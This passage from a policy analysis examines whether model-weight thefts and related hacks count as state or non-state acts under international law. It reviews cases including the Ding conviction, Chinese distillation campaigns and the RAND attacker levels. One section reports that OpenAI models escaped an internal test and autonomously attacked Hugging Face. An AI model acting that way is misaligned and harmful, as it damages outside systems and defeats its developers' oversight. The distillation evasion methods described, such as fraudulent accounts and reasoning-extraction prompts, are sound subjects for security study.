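The two cases also show how hard it was to prove every part of a breach of the agreement. The Boyusec charges contain good evidence of commercial value but name no government sponsor, while the APT10 charges name one but leave the purpose less certain. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that the alleged hacking violated the 2015 commitment. He supported this by noting that many of the victims worked in industries that China's "Made in China 2025" plan had singled out for promotion. That makes a commercial motive plausible but doesn't show that any Chinese company received the data.

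The same uncertainty surrounds more recent cases. In April 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington think tank, described charges against a hacker named Xu, whom Italy had arrested the year before and who was by then in US custody. Xu allegedly worked as a contract hacker for the MSS and stole COVID-19 research from American universities and other organisations (FDD, 2026). A government might want such research to protect its population, to help its drug companies, or both.

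### The stolen personnel records

In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on government employees, disclosed that hackers had broken into its database. The theft exposed the records of more than 22 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, soon called China the "leading suspect" (Garamone, 2015, *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue*). According to The Hill's *Intel chief*, he also said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

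Clapper was describing ordinary espionage by a state, which the agreement three months later did not forbid. Files on American officials can help a foreign intelligence service find or recruit spies, but they don't give companies a competitive advantage. The Obama administration decided in July not to blame China publicly, according to a Washington Post headline listed in CCDCOE's *Office of Personnel Management data breach (2015)*. The Daily Dot reported that experts regarded the theft as permissible political spying, and that Washington did not want to restrict its own spying.

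Shortly before Xi's September visit, Chinese police nevertheless arrested a handful of hackers whom the Chinese government later connected to the stolen records. *Chinese government has arrested hackers it says breached OPM database* (Dissent, 2015) quotes the Washington Post's report that US officials saw the arrests as an attempt to reduce tension. SC Magazine's *China announces it arrested hackers connected to OPM breach* adds that China had originally arrested the group, at the US government's request, over thefts from American companies. China did not name the hackers, and one US official told the Post that the Americans did not know whether they were the guilty people.

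On 1 December, ministers from the two countries met in Washington for the first of the cybercrime talks their presidents had agreed to hold. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the next day that they had discussed the hack of the personnel records, and that an investigation had found it to be "a criminal case rather than a state-sponsored cyber attack". The report, *China-US cyber security ministerial dialogue yields positive outcomes* (2015), also appeared on the Chinese government's website. Reuters' *China Says Hack of U.S. Government Was Not State Sponsored* noted that Xinhua did not say who had investigated or whether the Americans accepted the result. The Daily Dot found the claim only in Xinhua's English version, which suggests it was meant for foreign readers.

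American officials did not accept this view. In September 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, confirmed that China had been behind the theft, according to another headline in CCDCOE's list. But the criminal label could have been partly true. The people arrested could have been contractors whose customer ordered the theft and then disowned them, or moonlighters who stole the files on their own initiative. They could also have had nothing to do with the personnel records. Without names, charges or a public trial, outsiders can't tell which.

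The makeup of the Chinese delegation at the December meeting is a further reason for caution. The minister of public security led it, and MSS officials attended. If either ministry had hired the hackers, some of the people discussing the case with the Americans would have had an interest in its outcome.

In 2015, calling the hackers criminals let China offer arrests without admitting to espionage, and the United States could welcome the arrests without accepting the explanation. The label would be even more useful under a pact that covered only non-state theft. A government accused of stealing model weights could blame criminals, arrest several people and say it had done what the pact required. The victim's government couldn't check whether the people arrested were the thieves or whether a ministry had kept a copy. If it replied that the state was responsible, it would be arguing that the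 pact didn't apply.

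## Who has tried to steal from AI companies so far

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading developer's unreleased weights. Outsiders and employees have taken other things from AI companies, including chip designs and internal messages, and have gained unauthorized access to an unreleased model.

Model weights have leaked from smaller firms and from people who held them legitimately. In October 2022 an intruder broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and images, and its image model soon turned up on file-sharing networks. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online shortly after Meta began sending the weights to approved researchers. A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in January 2024, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In each case the public got the files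 for free. A private sale would leave fewer traces, so thieves may sell weights more often than this short list suggests.

Companies also keep some break-ins quiet. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of employees' discussions about its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI. Its executives did not consider the break-in a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but Karim Baratov would also have fitted that description, and he broke into email accounts for the FSB without knowing who the customer was.

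### Linwei Ding, the Google engineer

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by an insider. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. This material would help someone build the computing systems used to train models, but it did not include any models.

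According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material into Apple Notes on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier that they did not have to prove that the government sponsored the theft or received anything, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he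 promised to help China reach an international level of computing power, and to his plans to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

Chhabria found this insufficient. In June he wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, but put off deciding whether Ding also meant to benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August he threw out all seven espionage convictions but upheld the theft convictions. He saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He thought the evidence suggested, at most, that by late 2023 Ding had begun wanting to "make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google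 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

That ambition resembles i-Soon's when it stole emails first and offered them to ministries later, but i-Soon already had the ministries as customers, while Ding apparently only hoped for customers. Ding had already uploaded the documents by the time Chhabria thought he had formed those hopes, but he did not download them to his own computer until December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

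On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker, was sentenced to more than seven years.

The United States then punished businesses connected to Ding without having to prove a link to the Chinese state. On 19 October it sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up investor) and three related investment partnerships, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The trade-secrets law it used, the same one as in the Operation Zero case, also covers foreigners who only benefit from a significant theft. Ding is appealing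 the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case shows the risk of drafting a pact that depends on proving state involvement. Prosecutors had Ding in custody, Google's cooperation, Ding's own presentations and a legal test that did not require an order from Beijing, but they still failed to connect the theft to a government. A foreign ministry with less evidence would find it harder. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* also points out that a company that buys secrets in China is not the Chinese government.

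### Phishing emails and a borrowed password

OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had sent malicious emails to OpenAI employees earlier that year. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with an error and attached a file that would have installed spyware. OpenAI said its defences stopped the messages before they reached corporate inboxes. The company also found the group using ChatGPT to research targets and software flaws.

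It is hard to tell from this what the hackers wanted. Spyware on an engineer's computer could give them access to model weights, source code, customer data or private correspondence. Calling the hackers "China-based" is also a weaker claim than calling them "state-sponsored", since i-Soon, its freelance suppliers and a gang stealing cryptocurrency could all be based in China.

A more successful intrusion in April 2026 had no apparent connection to any government. Members of an online group that looks for information about unreleased AI models got access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had just decided not to release publicly. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, to work out where the model was. Euronews (2026)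 reports that the group then used Mythos regularly, and that Anthropic had no evidence of activity beyond the contractor's systems.

The announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model helped revive the US-China talks, and within weeks hobbyists were using the model with a borrowed password. They are not known to have copied its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out. They were clearly non-state actors, and tighter control of one contractor's account would have done more to stop them than any agreement between governments.

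### Six Chinese companies and the distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation. The agencies said the companies had been training their own models on answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

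Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that developers now commonly use distillation to produce synthetic training data. But American developers' terms of use forbid competitors from distilling their models. The developers also block access from China, so the six companies allegedly had to disguise their requests.

According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the companies opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that strip out identifying data, and grey-market services known as "transfer stations". If a developer blocked one route, the software automatically switched to another. In some prompts, they asked the model to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because that reasoning is valuable for training and developers usually hide it.

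Anthropic had reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in normal use. AI developers therefore have to spot connections between accounts instead of looking only for heavy users.

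Distillation differs from weight theft because the distiller never obtains the developer's weights. Every request passes through the developer's service, so the developer can charge for it, record it, refuse it or answer it badly. The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit a conversation's history, one of several changes meant to make its models' reasoning harder to extract. None of these measures would work against someone who had the weights.

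A company that can get most of what it wants by querying a model has little reason to risk a break-in. If developers get better at preventing distillation, stolen weights may become more attractive to the same companies. There is no public evidence that any of the six has tried to steal model weights.

China rejected the accusations the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, its commerce ministry said they had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" and described distillation as a neutral method used by developers worldwide, including American ones. The ministry had made similar arguments in July, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had done this while also arguing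 that the practice was widespread in both countries.

The ministry also complained of double standards, and it has a point. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* mentions that American developers face lawsuits from authors and news organisations over the material they trained on. But this doesn't explain why a company doing something normal would need thousands of fraudulent accounts. In July the ministry had offered another defence, that Chinese models are released very close in time to the American ones they supposedly copy. This is weak evidence, because a company can distil one American model while its rivals are still preparing the next.

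The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse Beijing of directing them. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including government papers, patents and academic articles, found Chinese entities using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. The review was published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Given the government papers, officials probably knew about the practice, but that doesn't mean the government ordered it.

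By the agencies' own account, the six companies were acting privately, so they would probably be non-state actors under Resolution 1540's definition. A pact that covered misuse as well as theft would then oblige Beijing to police Alibaba and DeepSeek for something it regards as normal business. Washington could avoid this by arguing that Beijing was behind the campaigns, but then the pact wouldn't cover them.

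Bessent wants to keep "nonstate actors" from getting advanced models, by which he presumably means criminals and terrorists. Taken literally, the term also covers every private company, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies with the money, chips and expertise to exploit a stolen model are neither criminals nor terrorists, so a pact meant to cover them would have to mention them specifically.

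### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked its infrastructure. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack. The models had escaped from an internal test. The German broadcaster DW reports that they included the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

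Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attacker was so sophisticated. The guess was right, but the same evidence would have fitted a state hacking group with a good model. One commentator quoted by KQED wrote that "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and expected such an intrusion to lead to a threat group label and eventually an indictment or sanctions. If OpenAI had kept silent, analysts might have named another threat group, as they did with APT41, and looked for a government behind it.

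Investigators have long treated skill as a clue to state backing, because few private groups could afford to hire enough skilled people. AI agents make that clue less useful, because a small gang with access to a strong model may soon leave traces that used to suggest a large team. An AI lab's agents can also cause an intrusion that nobody at the lab intended. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the American and Chinese governments could have spent the days before OpenAI's admission wondering whether one had attacked the other.

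KQED adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers to have disclosed such escapes, though others may have had them without disclosing them.

### How security plans rank attackers

Developers can't wait to find out who employs an attacker, so their security plans sort attackers mainly by ability. The most influential scheme comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It has five levels, based on how many people an operation involves, how long they have and how much they can spend:

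| Level | Typical attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agency on a standard job | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
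| 5 | Top state agency on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report pairs each level with a set of defences that should probably stop such an attacker. This makes sense for a security team, which needs to know what an attacker can do much more than who employs them.

Attackers in this market don't always operate at the level one would expect. i-Soon's main customers were state offices, but its attempt on the Defense Intelligence Agency belongs near the bottom of the scale because it consisted of phishing emails and failed. The group that reached Mythos was probably a level 1 or 2 attacker with help from an insider. QTFY was a private company, but its zero-day exploits and worldwide network of hijacked devices put it closer to level 4.

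Anthropic has tried to account for state-backed hacking groups in its safety policy. In the May 2025 version, the ASL-3 security standard aimed to protect weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out states that specifically target Anthropic, sophisticated insiders, and about ten unnamed non-state actors with "state-level resourcing or backing" that could develop new attacks using zero-day exploits.

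Under this standard, state-backed non-state groups are a normal threat to plan for, but they are also among the few attackers it did not guarantee protection against. A developer at that level of security depends on something other than its own defences to keep them away, perhaps the threat of punishment or an agreement between governments. But two governments would be most likely to disagree about whether these groups count as non-state, so a pact on non-state actors would be least dependable against the attackers that the developer's own defences may not stop.

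### What a thief could do with stolen weights

Stolen model weights would be harder to sell than stolen email. i-Soon had thousands of possible inboxes to break into and could charge up to about $75,000 for one, and an official could read the contents on an office computer. Only a few companies have a leading model to steal, and a buyer would also need the hardware to run it. In 2025, a server with eight H200 chips cost several hundred thousand dollars, which is several times the price of i-Soon's most expensive inbox.

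Chips are scarce even for large Chinese developers. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The shortage could make stolen weights less useful to such a company, because running them would take chips away from its own models, but it could also make them more tempting, because the company wouldn't need chips to train them.

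Someone selling stolen model weights would have trouble proving that they were real. An email thief can show a buyer one message as a sample, but a weight thief who let a buyer question the model might secretly be passing the questions to the developer's public service and returning its answers. To rule this out, the buyer would have to see the model run on a machine with no internet connection, or get the file before paying for it. Either arrangement would be difficult for criminals who don't know each other, but easier for a contractor with a long-standing customer in a ministry.

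Weights also lose commercial value quickly. i-Soon could resell information months after a break-in, but few buyers would pay much for a stolen model once a free one was equally good. Someone who wanted help with cyberattacks or weapons might care less about that, since an old model with its refusals removed could still be dangerous.

The thief can keep selling copies, and each new buyer makes the model worth less to the others, so the first buyer will probably want to prevent further sales. To do that, the buyer would have to control the thief by hiring them, watching them or threatening them with arrest, all of which are easier for a security service than for a company.

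## Sorting the cases into state and non-state

A thief who steals a model's weights independently, sells them to a security service and then works under its supervision becomes hard to classify as a private actor. International law has rules for when a state is responsible for such a person's actions. These rules settle some cases but exclude much of the state support that sustains this market. A state can usually pay hackers, shelter them and buy what they have stolen without becoming responsible for the theft itself.

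### When a state answers for a hacker

The rules come from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments widely accept the part on attribution as binding custom. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) applies them to hacking. Two of the four authors work at Chinese universities and two at European ones, so the points they agree on are a fair guide to what Chinese and Western governments might both accept.

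To bring a legal claim against a state, the victim must show both that the theft is attributable to that state and that it broke an obligation. No general rule clearly forbids one state from stealing commercial secrets from another, but a pact on model theft would create that obligation.

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for what its organs, including local ones, do in an official capacity. In 1999 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) told the United States that its international obligations also bound the governor of Arizona, who could halt an execution. By the same logic, China is responsible for what a police bureau in Chengdu does in an official capacity. The 2015 agreement left open whether a provincial office's knowledge counts as the government's, but under the general rules it probably would. A private company can also be an organ in practice, but only if it depends completely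 on the state. i-Soon competed for work and picked some of its own targets, so it wouldn't qualify.

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its officials' actions even when they exceed their powers. China is therefore responsible for a theft that an MSS officer orders without legal authority. Under Resolution 1540's definition, however, the same theft might count as non-state because the officer lacked "lawful authority".

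A state isn't responsible for its officials' purely private acts, but it can be hard to tell whether a moonlighting official's acts are purely private. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible after two army officers failed to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. The officers had acted for themselves, but they had used their rank and the army's facilities. Chen and colleagues, however, think that a state isn't responsible for an official who uses its computer systems purely for private gain. If APT41's hackers were state employees, as Mandiant thought possible, their use of espionage malware against game companies would fall somewhere between these positions. China could argue that the Mexican case is different because the officers acted openly as officers, while a hacker hides from the victim.

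Article 5 covers private bodies to which the law gives public powers, such as a railway company with its own police. The state is responsible for how the company uses those powers, but not for its ticket sales. i-Soon's certificate as a police supplier gave it no known public power, and NSO's export licence only allowed it to trade. The American companies in the August 2026 hacking programme would come much closer to being covered, since they are to work on the government's behalf.

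Most contractors come under Article 8, which applies to people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions are the simplest case. They needn't be detailed, but they have to cover the operation, and a hacker who clearly goes beyond them acts privately. The article doesn't require the hacker to know where the instructions come from, so Karim Baratov's ignorance of his customer would not relieve Russia of responsibility.

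A state can also become responsible for a private act afterwards, under Article 11, if it acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own. Iran did this after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, when its leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Approving of an act or passively benefiting from it is not enough. A government that denies all knowledge of a hacking company is very unlikely to adopt its work.

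### Why payment and tolerance may not be enough

Courts have disagreed about what "control" means. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua wanted the United States held responsible for everything the contras did. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) refused in 1986, because even heavy support and general influence did not prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed abuses. For hacking, Chen and colleagues take "effective control" to mean control of the specific operation from beginning to end, including the power to make it fail.

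The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in its 1999 judgment on Duško Tadić, when it decided whether the Bosnian Serb forces had acted on behalf of Yugoslavia. The judges found "overall control" sufficient, which means that a state supports an armed group and helps to plan or coordinate its activities, but need not control each operation. The passage reproduced in IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power* limits this test to groups with a military organisation. For a lone individual or a loose group, the judges required specific instructions from the state.

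The ICJ kept to the stricter test in 2007, when Bosnia argued that Yugoslavia was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica, as Cassese recounts in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007). Some lawyers prefer overall control for hacking, because states arrange their dealings with hackers to stay below the stricter threshold. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that the law has changed.

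Suppose a ministry pays a company a monthly fee, gives it malware and lets it choose its own victims. The ministry doesn't control any particular break-in, so the arrangement fails the effective control test. It probably fails the looser test too, because the ministry takes no part in the planning and the company isn't an armed group. Tolerating hackers is an even weaker basis for attribution. Harbouring hackers, funding them, supplying them with tools and ignoring their crimes are not enough for attribution under Article 8.

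The state may still be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1949 the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Mannan (2020), in *Projecting Power*, calls this duty "murky at best" for hacking, because governments don't agree on what it requires. The duty also understates the guilt of a government that secretly ordered a theft, since it would be responsible only for failing to prevent it.

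The victim normally also has to prove the link to a state, and Chen and colleagues find no rule that shifts the burden to the country from which the attack came. The group's Chinese and European members disagree about whether a government may base a public accusation on evidence it obtained illegally, for instance by secretly entering computers in the accused country. The Chinese members think it may not, while the Europeans think it may but has to answer separately for the intrusion. Whether such evidence is accepted could decide a case of weight theft, because the messages that would show who gave the order are probably on computers in the accused country.

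### Two scales for the cases in between

Maurer (2018), in *Cyber Mercenaries*, offers a scheme that covers more of these relationships. A passage quoted by Mannan calls the legal thresholds "so high that they are unlikely to be useful" in most situations that political leaders face. Maurer therefore counts as a proxy any intermediary whose hacking a state knowingly enables, even passively, and describes three kinds of relationship:

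- Delegation: the state hands over a task and keeps effective control, as the United States does with its military's cyber contractors.
- Orchestration: the state gives money, tools or other support to hackers who already share its goals. Iran's Revolutionary Guards did this with students who had been hacking independently.
- Sanctioning: the state knows about the hacking and lets it continue. (The word here means toleration, not punishment.) Russia's inaction during the 2007 attacks on Estonian websites is an example.

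A state can move between tolerating hackers, orchestrating them and delegating to them. *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber, 2018) describes China as tolerating hackers until about 2003, orchestrating them for the next decade, and mainly delegating to them under Xi Jinping. The book's heading for the last period is more cautious, describing the delegation as "aspirational". The i-Soon case supports that caution. The attack on Newspaper-1 looks like delegation, but the attempt to sell access to Organization-1's inboxes doesn't fit any of the three kinds well. The ministries had neither ordered nor supported that break-in, but they were more than bystanders, because the hackers were counting on them as customers.

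Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, complains that analysts try to identify the attacking machines first and then work up to a government, which often fails. Healey argues that leaders may find it more useful to know who is to blame than who carried out the attack, and proposes a ten-step spectrum of state responsibility. At the bottom, a government forbids an attack and helps to stop it, or forbids it but lacks the means to stop it. Further up, it ignores the attackers, encourages them, gives them some support, coordinates them or orders the attack. At the top, officials take part themselves, sometimes as rogue units and sometimes alongside private hackers.

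The spectrum doesn't specify when an attack counts as the state's. The think tank interface classes everything from "encouraged" upwards as state-backed, while the law of state responsibility generally sets the threshold several steps higher, near an order. A bureau known to buy stolen emails might be encouraging theft, which would make the theft state-backed under the interface's standard but private under the law.

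### The cases side by side

The table applies the four questions about a thief's ties to a government and adds the most likely legal result. It assumes that the allegations are true, although many have not been tested in court.

| Case | Who chose the target? | Who paid? | Who received the results? | Who could have stopped it? | Likely result in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon, Newspaper-1 | A police officer | Police, at least in part | Police | Chinese authorities | State act |
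| i-Soon, Organization-1 | i-Soon | No known payment | i-Soon, which offered access to two ministries | Chinese authorities | Private at first; state act for anything a ministry then ordered |
| APT41, espionage | Probably state clients | Probably state clients | Probably state clients | Chinese authorities | State act, if instructions can be proved |
| APT41, game thefts | The hackers | Buyers of game currency | The hackers | Chinese authorities | Private, unless they were officials acting as such |
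| Yin and Zhou | Mostly unknown | Zhou's buyers, including i-Soon | Mostly unknown | Chinese authorities | Unproven |
| QTFY's platform | QTFY or a customer | MSS, PLA and others | Depends on the customer | Chinese authorities | State act when officials use it; otherwise depends on instructions |
| Yahoo, journalists' and officials' accounts | FSB officers | FSB paid Baratov; Belan got protection | FSB | FSB | State act |
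| Yahoo, spam and card theft | Belan | Fraud victims and advertisers | Belan | FSB | Private |
| Evil Corp, ransomware | The gang | Victims | The gang | Russian authorities | Private |
| Pegasus, WhatsApp users | Government customers | Government customers | Government customers | The customers, NSO or Israel | Act of the customer's state |
| DarkMatter | Emirati intelligence | The Emirates | Emirati intelligence | The Emirates | Act of the Emirates |
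| Peter Williams | Williams | Operation Zero | The broker, then at least one other user | Trenchant | Private |
| Linwei Ding | Ding | Nobody, as far as is known | Ding | Google | Private |

The legal result depends largely on who chose the target. By that measure, a state is behind five of the thirteen entries and private people are behind six, while the Yin and QTFY entries can't be placed without more evidence. But a government could have stopped the hacking in eleven of the thirteen, so two diplomats could read the same table and disagree about whether most of this hacking is non-state.

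As the APT41 case showed, a profit motive doesn't make a hacker non-state. Chosun Expo, a North Korean front company, is an even clearer example. Mannan describes how it sold software and other services to ordinary customers while a political attaché watched its employees. American prosecutors linked one of those employees to the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and they say the hackers worked for the North Korean government.

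### When a job or a sale changes the answer

Giving each person or company one permanent label would misclassify most of the Chinese and Russian entries. Belan changed category within a single intrusion, and one QTFY router could carry an officer's traffic and a private customer's on the same day. Qi Haotian's objection that the state and non-state domains are not insulated from each other therefore applies to single break-ins as well as to the AI industry.

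A case is even harder to sort when a state buys what was stolen. Suppose a contractor steals a model's weights without being ordered to, and a ministry later buys them. The theft remains private in law, because a state doesn't adopt a theft just by benefiting from it. But the purchase is an act of the state, since the ministry is a state organ. An agreement that covered only theft wouldn't cover the purchase.

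If the ministry then asked for the next version of the model, the second theft would be on the ministry's instructions. Some lawyers would go further and say that a state adopts a private operation if its own cyber forces shield the hackers while they are still copying files, an argument that Chen and colleagues mention.

### Thieves who are clearly non-state

Some hackers have no visible connection to any government, and an agreement could at least cover them. The best example is Lapsus$, a loose group of mostly young people, some of them in Britain and Brazil. In February 2022 it broke into Nvidia and claimed to have copied about one terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed that the group had taken employees' passwords and some confidential information. A month later Lapsus$ published part of the source code of Microsoft's Bing search engine and Cortana assistant. Microsoft said the group had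 compromised a single account.

The answers to all four questions point to a non-state group here. The group chose its own victims, tried to extort money from some of them and posted much of what it took online. One of its demands was that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards, which an intelligence service would be unlikely to request. British police arrested seven people within weeks, and in August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's hacking.

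Attacks of this kind have continued in Britain, where police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 in July 2025 over attacks on Marks & Spencer and other retailers. On the evidence so far, the online group that used Claude Mythos with a contractor's login in 2026 also belongs in this category.

Terrorist groups are a less uniform category, because some have state sponsors. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, stole personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials from a retailer's server and passed them to Islamic State, which published them. No government is known to have been involved. But Iran has long sponsored Hezbollah. The overall control test was designed for organised armed groups of that sort, so a hacker who worked for one might turn out to be working for a state.

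Some hackers therefore belong in the non-state category, and two hostile governments could probably agree on most of them. It is less certain that these hackers could steal well-guarded weights. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data from Nvidia, which is enough to hold a model with a trillion weights, so size alone wouldn't have stopped the group from taking one. The group got in by buying passwords, hijacking phone numbers and offering to pay employees for access. These methods don't take a large budget, and software updates can't stop employees from accepting bribes.

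A developer can still make one employee's help insufficient for theft by requiring two people to approve any copying of weights and limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold them. Lapsus$, a group of teenagers, would fall around the second or third of RAND's five attacker levels, and Anthropic designed its ASL-3 standard to keep out criminals and ordinary insiders. The group would probably have failed against defences like these in 2022. It would have had a better chance against a smaller developer or a customer that held a copy of the weights, and the known leaks of weights came from such places.

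### How AI hacking tools change the answer

RAND's levels depend heavily on how many skilled people an attacker has, but AI agents can now do much of those people's work. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Models have improved greatly since then, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

As a rough illustration, if AI agents did nine-tenths of the work in an intrusion, a gang of ten could attempt what used to take 100 people, the number RAND gives for a leading state agency's standard operation. The gang would still lack a spy service's ability to intercept communications, place someone inside a company over several years and promise its hackers that they won't be arrested.

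Defenders use the same tools, and a leading AI developer can often use its best model to look for weaknesses before outsiders have anything comparable. A cloud provider or start-up that only stores a copy of the weights has less of this advantage. Clearly non-state groups can therefore probably threaten more of the places where weights are kept in 2026 than they could in 2022, though the best-guarded laboratories may be no easier to steal from.

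Maurer warned in Good Authority that less skilled hackers can do more harm than experts because they don't know how to limit their malware. Someone who gives an AI agent a vague goal may not know how to limit the agent either. The Hugging Face breach also does not clearly fit rules about people who follow instructions. Chen and colleagues note that automated operations can obscure the human involvement on which state responsibility usually depends.

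Whether a non-state pact clearly covers a theft can depend on what the thieves do with the weights. A group that sells them to a buyer with a data centre may well end up dealing with a state or a large company, and would then no longer be clearly non-state. Terrorists who wanted help with a weapon might need only one server and no buyer, so they would remain clearly non-state. A pact limited to such groups would still cover one of the dangers both governments fear most.

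### Customers, safety and permission

Outside that core, most of the hackers in these cases relied on a state for something they would have had trouble finding elsewhere. In China, they mainly relied on the state for customers. Goto and Seto contrast the Chinese police, who rely on contractors, with the armed forces and intelligence services of liberal democracies, which prefer to build their own capabilities and control operations directly. The Chinese police also outsource work unrelated to computers. Associations of Chinese emigrants have run unofficial police stations abroad for them, and the ministry can disown these associations if the host country investigates.

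Russian hackers mostly needed safety, and they could make money without the state. This makes their connection to the state harder to trace through contracts or payments, and it divides responsibility. If an officer takes a bribe to block an investigation into a ransomware attack, the officer's abuse of power is probably still an act of the Russian state under Article 7, but the attack itself remains private.

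Western companies depend more on formal permission. Mannan reports that contractors for US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, must use American staff who have top secret clearances and do not work remotely. Such close supervision makes contractors less likely to hack on their own initiative, though Williams still stole from inside a vendor that served intelligence agencies.

A government that signs contracts, approves targets and supervises the work produces the evidence that the legal rules require for attribution, while one that only lets hackers know what it would buy, or whom it won't arrest, produces very little. The awkward result is that the United States could find it harder to deny responsibility for a company in its new hacking programme than China would for Organization-1, or Russia for a ransomware gang.

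## Ways to word an agreement that covers contractors and freelancers

Negotiators don't have to define a non-state actor if their agreement never uses the term. They could ban anyone from stealing weights, make each government police its own territory, ban the trade in stolen weights, or focus on developers' security. An invented example helps compare these options with a pact limited to non-state thieves.

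### One invented theft

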